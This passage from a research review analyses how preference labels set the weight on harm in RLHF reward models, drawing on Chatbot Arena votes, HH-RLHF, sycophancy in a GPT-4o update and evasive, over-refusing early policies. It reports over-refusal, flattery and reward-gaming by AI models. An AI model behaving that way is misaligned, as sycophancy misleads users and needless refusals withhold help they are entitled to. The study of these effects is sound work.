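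These annotators were rating requests, so the 13-point difference can't be converted into a harm weight for choosing between responses. But inconsistency can also shrink the harm penalty that a reward model learns from preference pairs. If attentive annotators choose the safer response 90% of the time, the corresponding reward gap is 2.20. If 30% of the workforce chooses at random, the safer response gets only 78% of the votes and the fitted gap falls to 1.27, even though the attentive annotators care about harm as much as before.

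Other disagreements are stable differences between people. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of safety ratings built to study such differences, with raters from two countries or regions, five main ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders. It has over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots, or nearly 1,900 ratings per conversation. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the dataset's categories as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. Most preference data has a single vote per pair, but with this many ratings researchers can see whether people disagree about a conversation along demographic lines or within every group.

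DICES models the disagreements by demographic group but cautions that more work is needed to determine what they should mean for safety decisions. Hiring can change how heavily the reward weights harm even if no annotator changes their mind. Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of another choose the safer response in a pair. If the workforce is drawn equally from both groups, that response gets 75% of the votes and a reward gap of 1.10. If 80% of the workforce comes from the more cautious group, the share rises to 84% and the gap to 1.66, an increase of about half in the weight on harm.

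### How agreement can imitate weight

The same arithmetic applies to comparing harm with helpfulness if people agree more about one than the other. For *RMB*, a benchmark for testing reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked three students to compare pairs of responses, with no ties allowed. The students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

Suppose that each annotator independently picks the better response with probability p, and that p is the same for every pair. Two annotators agree if both pick the better response or both pick the worse one, so

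agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 70% on helpfulness gives p ≈ 0.82, and agreement of 86% on harmlessness gives p ≈ 0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these correspond to reward gaps of about 1.5 and 2.5.

Suppose one reward model learns from both sets of labels and the two gaps add. One response is safer than its rival by 2.5, the typical gap in the harmlessness pairs, and less helpful by 1.5, the typical gap in the helpfulness pairs. Its reward is therefore higher by 1, and the model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer it. Although no annotator compared harm with helpfulness, harm counts for more in this reward because annotators agreed more often about which response was less harmful than about which was more helpful.

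This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real model's harm weight. It treats the published figures as agreement between two annotators. If they record how often all three agreed, the probabilities become 0.89 and 0.95 and the gaps 2.1 and 3.0, so the gap for harm is still larger, but by a smaller ratio. The assumption that all pairs are alike is more doubtful. If half the pairs were obvious and half were toss-ups, two annotators would agree 75% of the time. The formula would then give a gap of 1.76, which is far too small for the obvious pairs and far too large for the toss-ups.

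The choice of pairs also affects agreement. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments matched human ones on 78.0% of their harmlessness pairs, but on 89.1% of those in RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that sets refusals against harmful answers. Their own set includes harder pairs, in which both responses are safe but one gives better guidance. If human annotators also agree more when one response refuses and the other complies, a developer who collects mainly those pairs will get larger reward gaps for harm than one who collects subtle cases.

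An obvious harm can outweigh a worse one that is easy to miss, even without any negativity bias, because labels record annotators' votes rather than the severity of the harm. If 95% of annotators reject a slur and only 70% reject a confidently stated drug dose that is wrong and could kill someone, the fitted reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so the reward model penalizes the slur more than three times as heavily.

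### Raters under strain

People who label violent or abusive material for long periods may come to judge responses differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose this hypothesis and a plan to test it, but have no data yet. They cite well-documented distress among content moderators, whose work resembles safety labeling. There is much less direct evidence about people who compare responses, but some of them may also label such material, and some prompts in preference data describe abuse or suicide.

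They argue that such a bias would not average out. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. The overall preference for that kind of response then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, however many annotators the developer hires. If the preference was 50% before, it is now 53%, and the reward gap grows from zero to about 0.12. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of that kind of response in the trained policy by 3.3.

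The effect would be larger on pairs where annotators already agree. Raising a 92% majority to 95% is also a 3-point shift, but it adds 0.50 to the reward gap, about four times as much. If annotators agree most about harm, a small bias in their labels would distort the reward most on pairs that involve harm.

Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to detect. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together they provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent annotators. Checking whether colleagues agree wouldn't reveal the bias either, because people under the same strain may drift in the same direction.

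The hypothesis predicts that strained annotators would favor responses that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that models trained on their labels would answer ambiguous messages about suicide with emotional support more often than with a formulaic refusal. It doesn't predict whether these annotators would give harm more weight or less. With requests for dangerous information, long exposure could plausibly make people either more alert to harm or numb to it. Developers could test the hypothesis with records they may already have, by checking whether each annotator's choices drift after a run of distressing prompts. If choices stayed stable once the analysis accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would be much less convincing.

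## How users vote on refusals and harmful answers

On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed language models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors are unpaid and get no guidelines about harm. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers also train reward models on them. When a model declines a request, an Arena visitor may leave without the answer they wanted, while a paid annotator usually loses nothing.

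### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 Arena votes, each from a conversation with a single prompt. He called a response an ethical refusal if the model declined the task on legal, moral or safety grounds, even if it also suggested an alternative. He called it a technical refusal if the model declined because it lacked the information or ability, for example when asked for the current gold price. A response that raised either kind of concern but still attempted the task counted as a disclaimer. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier matched his labels on 88% of the responses he held back for testing.

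| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the votes, technical refusals 13%, and answers with an ethical disclaimer 27%, so users minded a warning much less than a refusal. Excluding ties, the overall figures correspond to a Bradley-Terry reward gap in favor of the other response of about 1.85 for ethical refusals and about 1.06 for technical refusals.

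Pasch also estimated the effect of a refusal after accounting for which two models were compared, the type and length of both responses, and how closely each response matched the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. He suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem to judge the user, while a technical refusal only admits a limitation. The gap could also arise because the two kinds of refusal respond to different prompts. When one model refuses because it can't look up the gold price, the other may offer an outdated or invented price, which is little use, but when one model declines to write a rude joke, the other may write the joke the user wanted. Showing people both kinds of refusal for the same prompt would separate these explanations.

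Users were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request was risky. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the tool did not flag, including requests for lighthearted jokes and help with cheating in video games. Many votes against refusals were therefore probably objections to over-refusal.

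The results for individual categories are less reliable. Refusals won 15% of the time on prompts about illegal activity and 5% on prompts about violence. But the published win, loss and tie rates are identical for violence and sexual content, and also for illegal activity and violent illegal activity, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The flags also describe the request, not the competing response, which might have been dangerous, harmless or another refusal.

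### Automated judges are more lenient

Developers now often use language models instead of human raters as judges. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among users.

These win rates exaggerate the difference because the automated judges rarely declared ties. When both responses are refusals, a user may well call it a tie, but a judge that picks one adds both a win and a loss for refusals. In a better comparison, which accounts for what the other response was, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points among users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. (The 32 differs from the earlier 37 because this analysis did not adjust for which models wrote the responses.) A technical refusal lowered the chance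 by 20 points among users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama.

Both judges penalized technical refusals more than ethical ones, while users penalized ethical refusals more. Pasch thinks safety training taught the judges to treat ethical refusals as good behavior. This is plausible, but he did not test it, and he takes no position on whether users or judges are right. A developer who replaced user votes with GPT-4o's judgments would get a reward model that penalizes ethical refusals much less, even if nobody had decided to give harm more weight.

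### Finding preferences without choosing them in advance

Pasch decided beforehand to look for refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) that searches a dataset for whatever differences between responses predict the votes. They applied it to seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

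The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any one pair. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is especially strong. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the feature's actual values. Finally, they estimate how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, allowing for differences in length.

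On average, predictions based on the features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model's predictions did. The features are correlated with votes, so a feature may predict votes without being what voters cared about. In one of the seven datasets, for example, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability won much less often, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions.

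On Arena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues checked pairs in which this feature was strong and found refusals of toxic requests paired with responses that often contained unsafe material. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. But the 31-point effect probably doesn't reflect safety refusals alone, because the feature appeared in 16% of pairs, while a separate check found explicit refusals in only 8.8%.

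HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, showed the opposite preference. Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. In PRISM, a dataset in which people discussed contentious subjects with many different models, refusing to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered that chance by 14 points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. PRISM's participants seem to have wanted a balanced answer rather than compliance or refusal.

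The prompts, the responses and the purpose of the data all differed, so this contrast doesn't show that Arena's voters have worse values than Anthropic's annotators. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets. The reward model then blends the two preferences if the prompts look similar, but if they look different, it may learn to favor refusal for one style of request and compliance for another.

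Movva and colleagues also tried correcting the Arena data. They swapped the winner and the loser in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the result. When trained on the original votes, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models where guessing would score 25%. After 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas.

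A score far below chance means the votes had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe responses. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. By swapping labels, the developer also overrules users and decides how much weight harm gets in those pairs. The choice of pairs matters because swapping one in which the refusal was needless would teach the reward model to prefer needless refusals.

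The same correction changed the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the site's Elo scale, a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of comparisons. Sixteen of the 30 ranked models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who wants to rank high on such a leaderboard therefore has a reason to make its models refuse less.

### Disliking refusals is different from not minding harm

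A vote against a refusal could mean that the user wanted the help, resented being refused or gave little weight to the harm. To see how these combine, take the detailed answer from earlier examples, with helpfulness h = 8 and harm c = 3, and compare it with a refusal that offers no help and does no harm. Suppose that being refused also annoys the user by an amount k = 2. The user picks the answer if

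8 − 3w > −2,

which holds for any harm weight w below 3.33. Without the annoyance, the limit would be 2.67. A user with a weight of 3 therefore votes for the harmful answer only because refusals are annoying.

Users' votes also depend on who would be harmed. Only the user loses out when a model refuses, while a scam message or instructions for a weapon would mostly harm other people. If a user gives harm to themselves a weight of 4 and harm to strangers a weight of 1, a detailed answer that endangers the user is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the user prefers the refusal at −2. An answer that endangers a stranger is worth 8 − 3 = 5, so the user prefers the answer. An outside rater who applied a weight of 4 to everyone would choose the refusal both times. Some Arena visitors are also just testing models and don't plan to act on the answers, so they may reasonably think their request will harm nobody.

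Arena votes are poor evidence against negativity bias. The bias predicts a majority for the safer response only when the two responses differ as much in harm as in helpfulness. A refusal usually withholds most or all of the help, and much of the harm it prevents would not have affected the voter. Loss aversion could even lead users to vote against refusals, because a user who expected an answer may see a refusal as a loss.

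Researchers can separate the explanations by looking at pairs in which neither response refuses. Movva and colleagues did this for one feature. Arena voters were 14 points less likely to choose a response that avoided sexual or intimate descriptions, and the effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. These voters wanted the content itself and weren't just reacting to a refusal. But sexual role-play that an adult asks for may harm nobody, so this is weak evidence that voters are indifferent to harm. Pairs of equally useful answers that differ only in the danger to someone else would provide stronger evidence.

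### Partial answers and explanations

Refusals may lose votes partly because of how they are written. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals did better, and an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better. Longer refusals may contain reasons or alternatives, but this analysis can't show whether those caused the improvement.

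Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested different refusals in an experiment. They gave 480 participants in the United States neutral-sounding requests along with a motive to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a lighthearted book, or might want to adapt the jokes to offend a particular group. Participants then saw one of five kinds of response:

- a flat refusal
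- a refusal with reasons
- an offer of related but safer information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details
- a complete answer

Each participant rated eight responses on qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

Participants liked complete answers best, whatever motive they had been asked to imagine. Partial compliance was next best, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. Whether the response matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than any other factor, and the imagined motive explained almost none.

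The experiment provides little evidence about harmful answers, even though the preference for complete answers seems to suggest that people with bad intentions want models to help them. The researchers made sure that no response contained harmful content, so a complete answer to someone with a malicious motive was only a list of classic jokes. Participants were also playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how seriously they took it. The comparison between kinds of refusal is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on participants believing that they were about to do harm.

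Satisfaction ratings may also miss a drawback of partial compliance as the researchers defined it. The response is deliberately vague, with no notice that anything has been left out, so a user may be more satisfied partly because they don't realize they have been refused. This matters most for people with a legitimate need, who might look elsewhere if they knew the answer was incomplete.

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score the same five kinds of response. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the alternatives to a complete answer, although it was the one users liked best. Several of the models scored flat refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. These scores may help explain why the nine language models in the study rarely used partial compliance. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers.

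Explanations also make users more satisfied with refusals unrelated to safety. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still more satisfied with hallucinations, answers that the model had made up, than with refusals. A false answer can harm the person who asked for it, so the preference for answers isn't limited to cases where the harm falls on someone else. Users may not notice the harm, just as the paid annotators missed most of the factual errors in assertive text.

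### When refused users stop talking

Arena voters always have a second response to choose from. In ordinary use, someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, change the subject or leave. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used two large public collections of chatbot conversations to estimate how often refusals make people leave. It counted a user as continuing if they sent another message after the model's first response.

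People who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Users refused by one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but after adjusting for prompt content, Kireyev estimated the effect of the refusal at only 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The method relies on the randomness in how language models choose their words, which means the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. Kireyev restricted the data to prompts with at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. He then compared refused and answered conversations, using the prompt's embedding and risk score to estimate how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue. If the refused prompts don't otherwise differ from similar ones that got an answer, the remaining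 difference in how often users continue is the effect of the refusal.

He applied this to 15 models. Four of them appeared in two pools of conversations, which made 19 combinations of model and data, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would continue by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The penalty for refusing was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points. It fell to 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, showed almost no effect, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to +0.3 points. The penalty also depended on the users. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts, so developers can't apply a single figure to all products.

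Users may continue a conversation even when they are dissatisfied with it. In the risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals appeared to increase continuation by 8.2 points, although the uncertainty range included no effect and a decrease. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages these users sent next repeated or escalated the refused request. Many other users sent an empty message, which made the model try again. A developer who rewarded continued conversation would therefore be counting persistent attempts to get around a refusal as a success.

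The estimates would be wrong if refused prompts differed from answered ones in a way the embedding missed, such as a phrase meant to trick the model. For six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn some of the others. The most cautious models are the hardest to study because they answer too few risky prompts. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of them, which left too few similar prompts with answers for comparison.

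Kireyev warns against using the method to maximize engagement alone. A company can see in its conversation logs that a user left after a refusal, but not that the refusal spared someone else harm. People may also avoid models that refuse, or stop sending them risky requests. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena votes to model both choices. If people who want risky content move to more permissive services, each company's feedback will come from users who already tolerate its rules.

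### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in the reward for GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back on April 28. The update's training had made direct use of user approval. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

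The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, it is unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

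Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 1.5 points higher for the flattering one. If the ratings are added to the total with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still leads by 0.25. If their weight is 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, so a modest change in weights can reverse a model's behavior.

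OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a weak safeguard against this fault because it relied on users' approval, which was also part of the new training reward.

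*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how a small bias in ratings can become a large one in the trained model. Training initially increases agreement with the user if, among the responses the starting model already writes, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that don't. Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with a user's mistaken belief, and raters prefer them 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If every agreeing response gets the same advantage, the best policy agrees 34% of the time when the drift penalty β is 1 and 76% of the time when β is 0.1.

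Users vote against refusals by a much wider margin. On the prompts that the moderation tool flagged, Pasch's figures give a reward gap of about 1.36 against ethical refusals, excluding ties. If a model that initially refuses 90% of such requests were trained only on that reward, it would refuse about 70% of them with β at 1 and almost none with β at 0.1.

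## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data in one preference model

A reward model trained only on users' votes would teach a policy to stop refusing. A developer can counter this by also collecting labels about harm and training one reward model on both. In the best-known attempt, from April 2022, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had crowdworkers judge help and harm in two separate tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the tasks and the single reward model, called a preference model, trained on data from both. Anthropic later released the data as HH-RLHF.

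### Two tasks and one kind of label

In both tasks, a worker chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from it. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with a text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into using offensive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

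Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. When Anthropic chose its regular workers, about 20 people had written roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

The data came in three batches, from successively better models:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
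| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, showing the best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

Most of the experiments used the first two batches, which together hold 96,000 helpfulness pairs and 44,000 harmlessness pairs.

To combine the two sets of labels, Bai and colleagues treated the less harmful reply as the preferred one. "More helpful" and "less harmful" both became "better", and the reward model's input did not show which question the worker had answered. Workers had also marked how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a pair in which one reply was far more dangerous than the other counted the same as a pair in which one was somewhat ruder.

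### What the mix of data changed

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on sets of 42,000 pairs. The mix ranged from all helpfulness pairs to all harmlessness pairs in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness-only models usually ranked the less helpful reply higher, probably because they had learned from prompts meant to provoke harmful replies that holding back was better, and applied this to all requests.

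Models trained on a mixture did well on both tests, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. Bai and colleagues also kept the data fixed and multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a weight λ, and larger models were again less sensitive to the change. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. Accuracy averaged over both tests was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. There were 2.2 times as many helpfulness pairs as harmlessness pairs, so a λ of about 2 gives the two sets similar total weight.

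Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the type of request and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models are better at this. The form of the loss supports this explanation. If all the labels on a recognizable type of request come from the harmlessness task, λ multiplies every term in the loss for that type, which doesn't change where the loss is lowest.

The weight λ on harmlessness data matters when the reward model's input doesn't show which question a worker was asked. Suppose 90% of helpfulness workers would prefer a detailed answer to a safe one, while only 10% of harmlessness workers would find it the less harmful of the two. With λ at 1 and Anthropic's proportions of 96 helpfulness labels to 44 harmlessness labels, the detailed answer wins 65% of the labels and leads by 0.61 in reward. With the same labels but λ at 3, its weighted share falls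 to 44% and the safe answer leads by 0.25. With λ at 10, the safe answer leads by 1.13.

### Where the harm weight came from

Neither task had workers judge how much help was worth giving up to avoid some harm. The harm weight w was close to zero in the helpfulness question and extremely high in the harmlessness question. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, describes the harmlessness workers as judging only which response was more harmful. The preference for refusals that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may therefore reflect the harmlessness question more than the workers' values.

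Harm also had some weight in the helpfulness task. Anthropic told workers that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, but it let each worker decide how much weight to give harm.

The harm weight in the reward model thus depended on the instructions, how the model sorted requests, and the mix of data for requests it couldn't sort. Later users of the dataset have changed the mix, perhaps without meaning to change the weight. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removes long examples and trains on 35,908 harmlessness pairs and 34,873 helpfulness pairs. Harmlessness pairs make up 51% of this data, compared with 31% of the data used in most of Anthropic's experiments. In the example above, that change alone would turn the detailed answer's lead of 0.61 into a near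 tie.

Bai and colleagues also gave bad replies no extra weight in the reward, which was the reward model's score. They thought it might be better to penalize bad behavior more strongly to improve the worst outputs, but left that for future work.

### Why the models became evasive

Early in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. One policy's rewards on provocative prompts reached the upper end of the range found in the comparison data, while its rewards on ordinary requests stayed within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

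Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn. A policy can score very well on a provocative prompt by replying with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognize the prompt as harmful. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. They call a model that does this a "hostage negotiator", and their data contained few examples of such replies.

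The cause was that the conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so it tended to get worse with every turn. After the first turn, the reward model's training data almost never included a skillful answer to a harmful request. The model could learn which of two poor replies was worse, but not what a very good one would look like. Having workers mark the worse reply does not explain this by itself, because that label also identifies the better reply, unless choosing and rejecting differ as Shafir claimed.

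*Elephant in the Room* (2024) presents a cleaned version of HH-RLHF. The cleaning removed 903 of about 2,300 harmlessness pairs as toxic, meaning that even the preferred reply was harmful. In one of these, the preferred reply told the user to "get a new mom".

Training did little to restrain a policy that had found an easy way to score well. The drift penalty β was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unnecessary. At that value, if a stock refusal had a reward lead of 0.01, its odds would be multiplied by about 22,000 in the theoretical best policy, although actual training stops long before reaching that policy.

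Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when they trained the policy. This was another change of mix that in effect changed the harm weight. But a later policy did not get better at telling the less harmful reply from the more harmful one, which they attribute to the large share of helpfulness prompts. Workers still preferred models trained only to be helpful when judging helpfulness alone.

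For future data, Anthropic planned to have workers choose the best reply to a provocation. In an early trial of this approach, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and also reward the model for avoiding it. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started from models trained only for helpfulness and used AI feedback to make them harmless.

### How a strong objection gets lost

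Pooling the two sets of labels is one case of a general problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. In Anthropic's data, this includes which question the worker answered and who the worker was. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for any such labels, the fitted reward follows the Borda count, which is each response's average rate of winning.

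The proof uses a property of the Bradley-Terry loss. If every pair is equally common, then minimizing the loss makes each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

Suppose 100 raters compare three responses to the same request: a detailed answer with one dangerous passage, a careful answer without it, and a refusal. Eighty don't notice the danger or don't mind it. The other 20 consider the detailed answer a disaster.

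| Response | Value to 80 raters | Value to 20 raters | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and dangerous | 8 | −40 | −1.6 | 80% | 2.60 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.89 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.00 |

The dangerous answer has the lowest average value of the three but gets the highest reward. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the difference in reward would multiply the odds of the dangerous answer over the careful one by more than 1,000.

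The last two columns would be the same if the 20 objectors valued the dangerous answer at −4,000 instead of −40. The strength of their objection matters only if it moves the answer past another one in their ranking. If they had valued it at 3, above the refusal, its win rate would have been 90%, so valuing it at −40 lowers its win rate by only 10 percentage points.

The number of objectors has a much larger effect. If more than a third of the raters put the dangerous answer last, the careful answer gets the higher reward, even if most raters still prefer the dangerous one. This would happen even if the objectors valued the dangerous answer only slightly below the refusal.

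The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. With four refusals instead of one, the careful answer's average win rate rises to 84%, because every rater prefers it to every refusal. The dangerous answer stays at 80% and falls to second place. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score as the chance of beating a response drawn at random from the candidate pool, so the score depends on what the pool contains. A developer can therefore change the trade-off between harm and help by adding responses to the pool, just as Anthropic could by adding pairs of one kind.

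Better fitting can't solve the problem, because votes don't contain enough information to recover average values. Suppose half of one group values response B 3 points more than A, and the other half values it 1 point less. On average, the group favors B by 1 point. In a second group, half value B 1 point more and half value it 3 points less, so on average the group favors A by 1 point. Both groups split their votes evenly, so no method can tell them apart from those votes.

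Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if disagreement among raters has the same spread for every response and isn't too unusual in shape. The spread is unlikely to be the same when some responses could be harmful, because raters are likely to disagree much more about a risky answer than about a bland one.

### Predicting a spread of scores

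Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced levels. The predicted range should be wide when judgments of a response differ between raters or between the questions they were asked.

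They tested this on HH-RLHF, but had to alter the data first. Reward models trained on the original labels could predict from the prompt whether the worker had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. To hide which criterion applied, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the worker, its labels matched the worker's 63% of the time.

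They then used the reward model to score 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each pair had one safe reply and one that complied with the jailbreak. They recorded how often the reward model scored the complying reply higher, and how often its scores matched workers' judgments of which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful.

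| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the unsafe reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

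Mixing the labels produced a compromise, a reward model that preferred the unsafe reply a quarter of the time. The harmlessness-only model scored at chance on helpfulness, whereas Anthropic's had scored far below chance. The difference is probably due to the relabeling, because GPT-3.5 had also judged harm on many ordinary requests, which made this model less likely to learn to always prefer the unhelpful reply.

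The new models detected the mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores the responses could explain. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 89% with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both.

The preference for unsafe replies fell in the cautious rows, where responses are ranked by the 1st percentile of their predicted score distribution instead of the mean. Predicting a spread did not reduce the preference by itself. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose an unsafe reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unsafe reply wins on the mean, but its cautious score is −2.66, compared with −0.17 for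 the refusal. This rule gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones, much as Bai and colleagues had suggested but not tried.

The best cautious model scored the unsafe reply higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single score. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The other cautious model did so in 38 pairs, and the difference between 38 and 47 could easily be due to chance. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on cautious scores would behave. Because GPT-3.5 relabeled half the data, the results show how hidden criteria can cause harm, but not how much harm they caused in Anthropic's own models.

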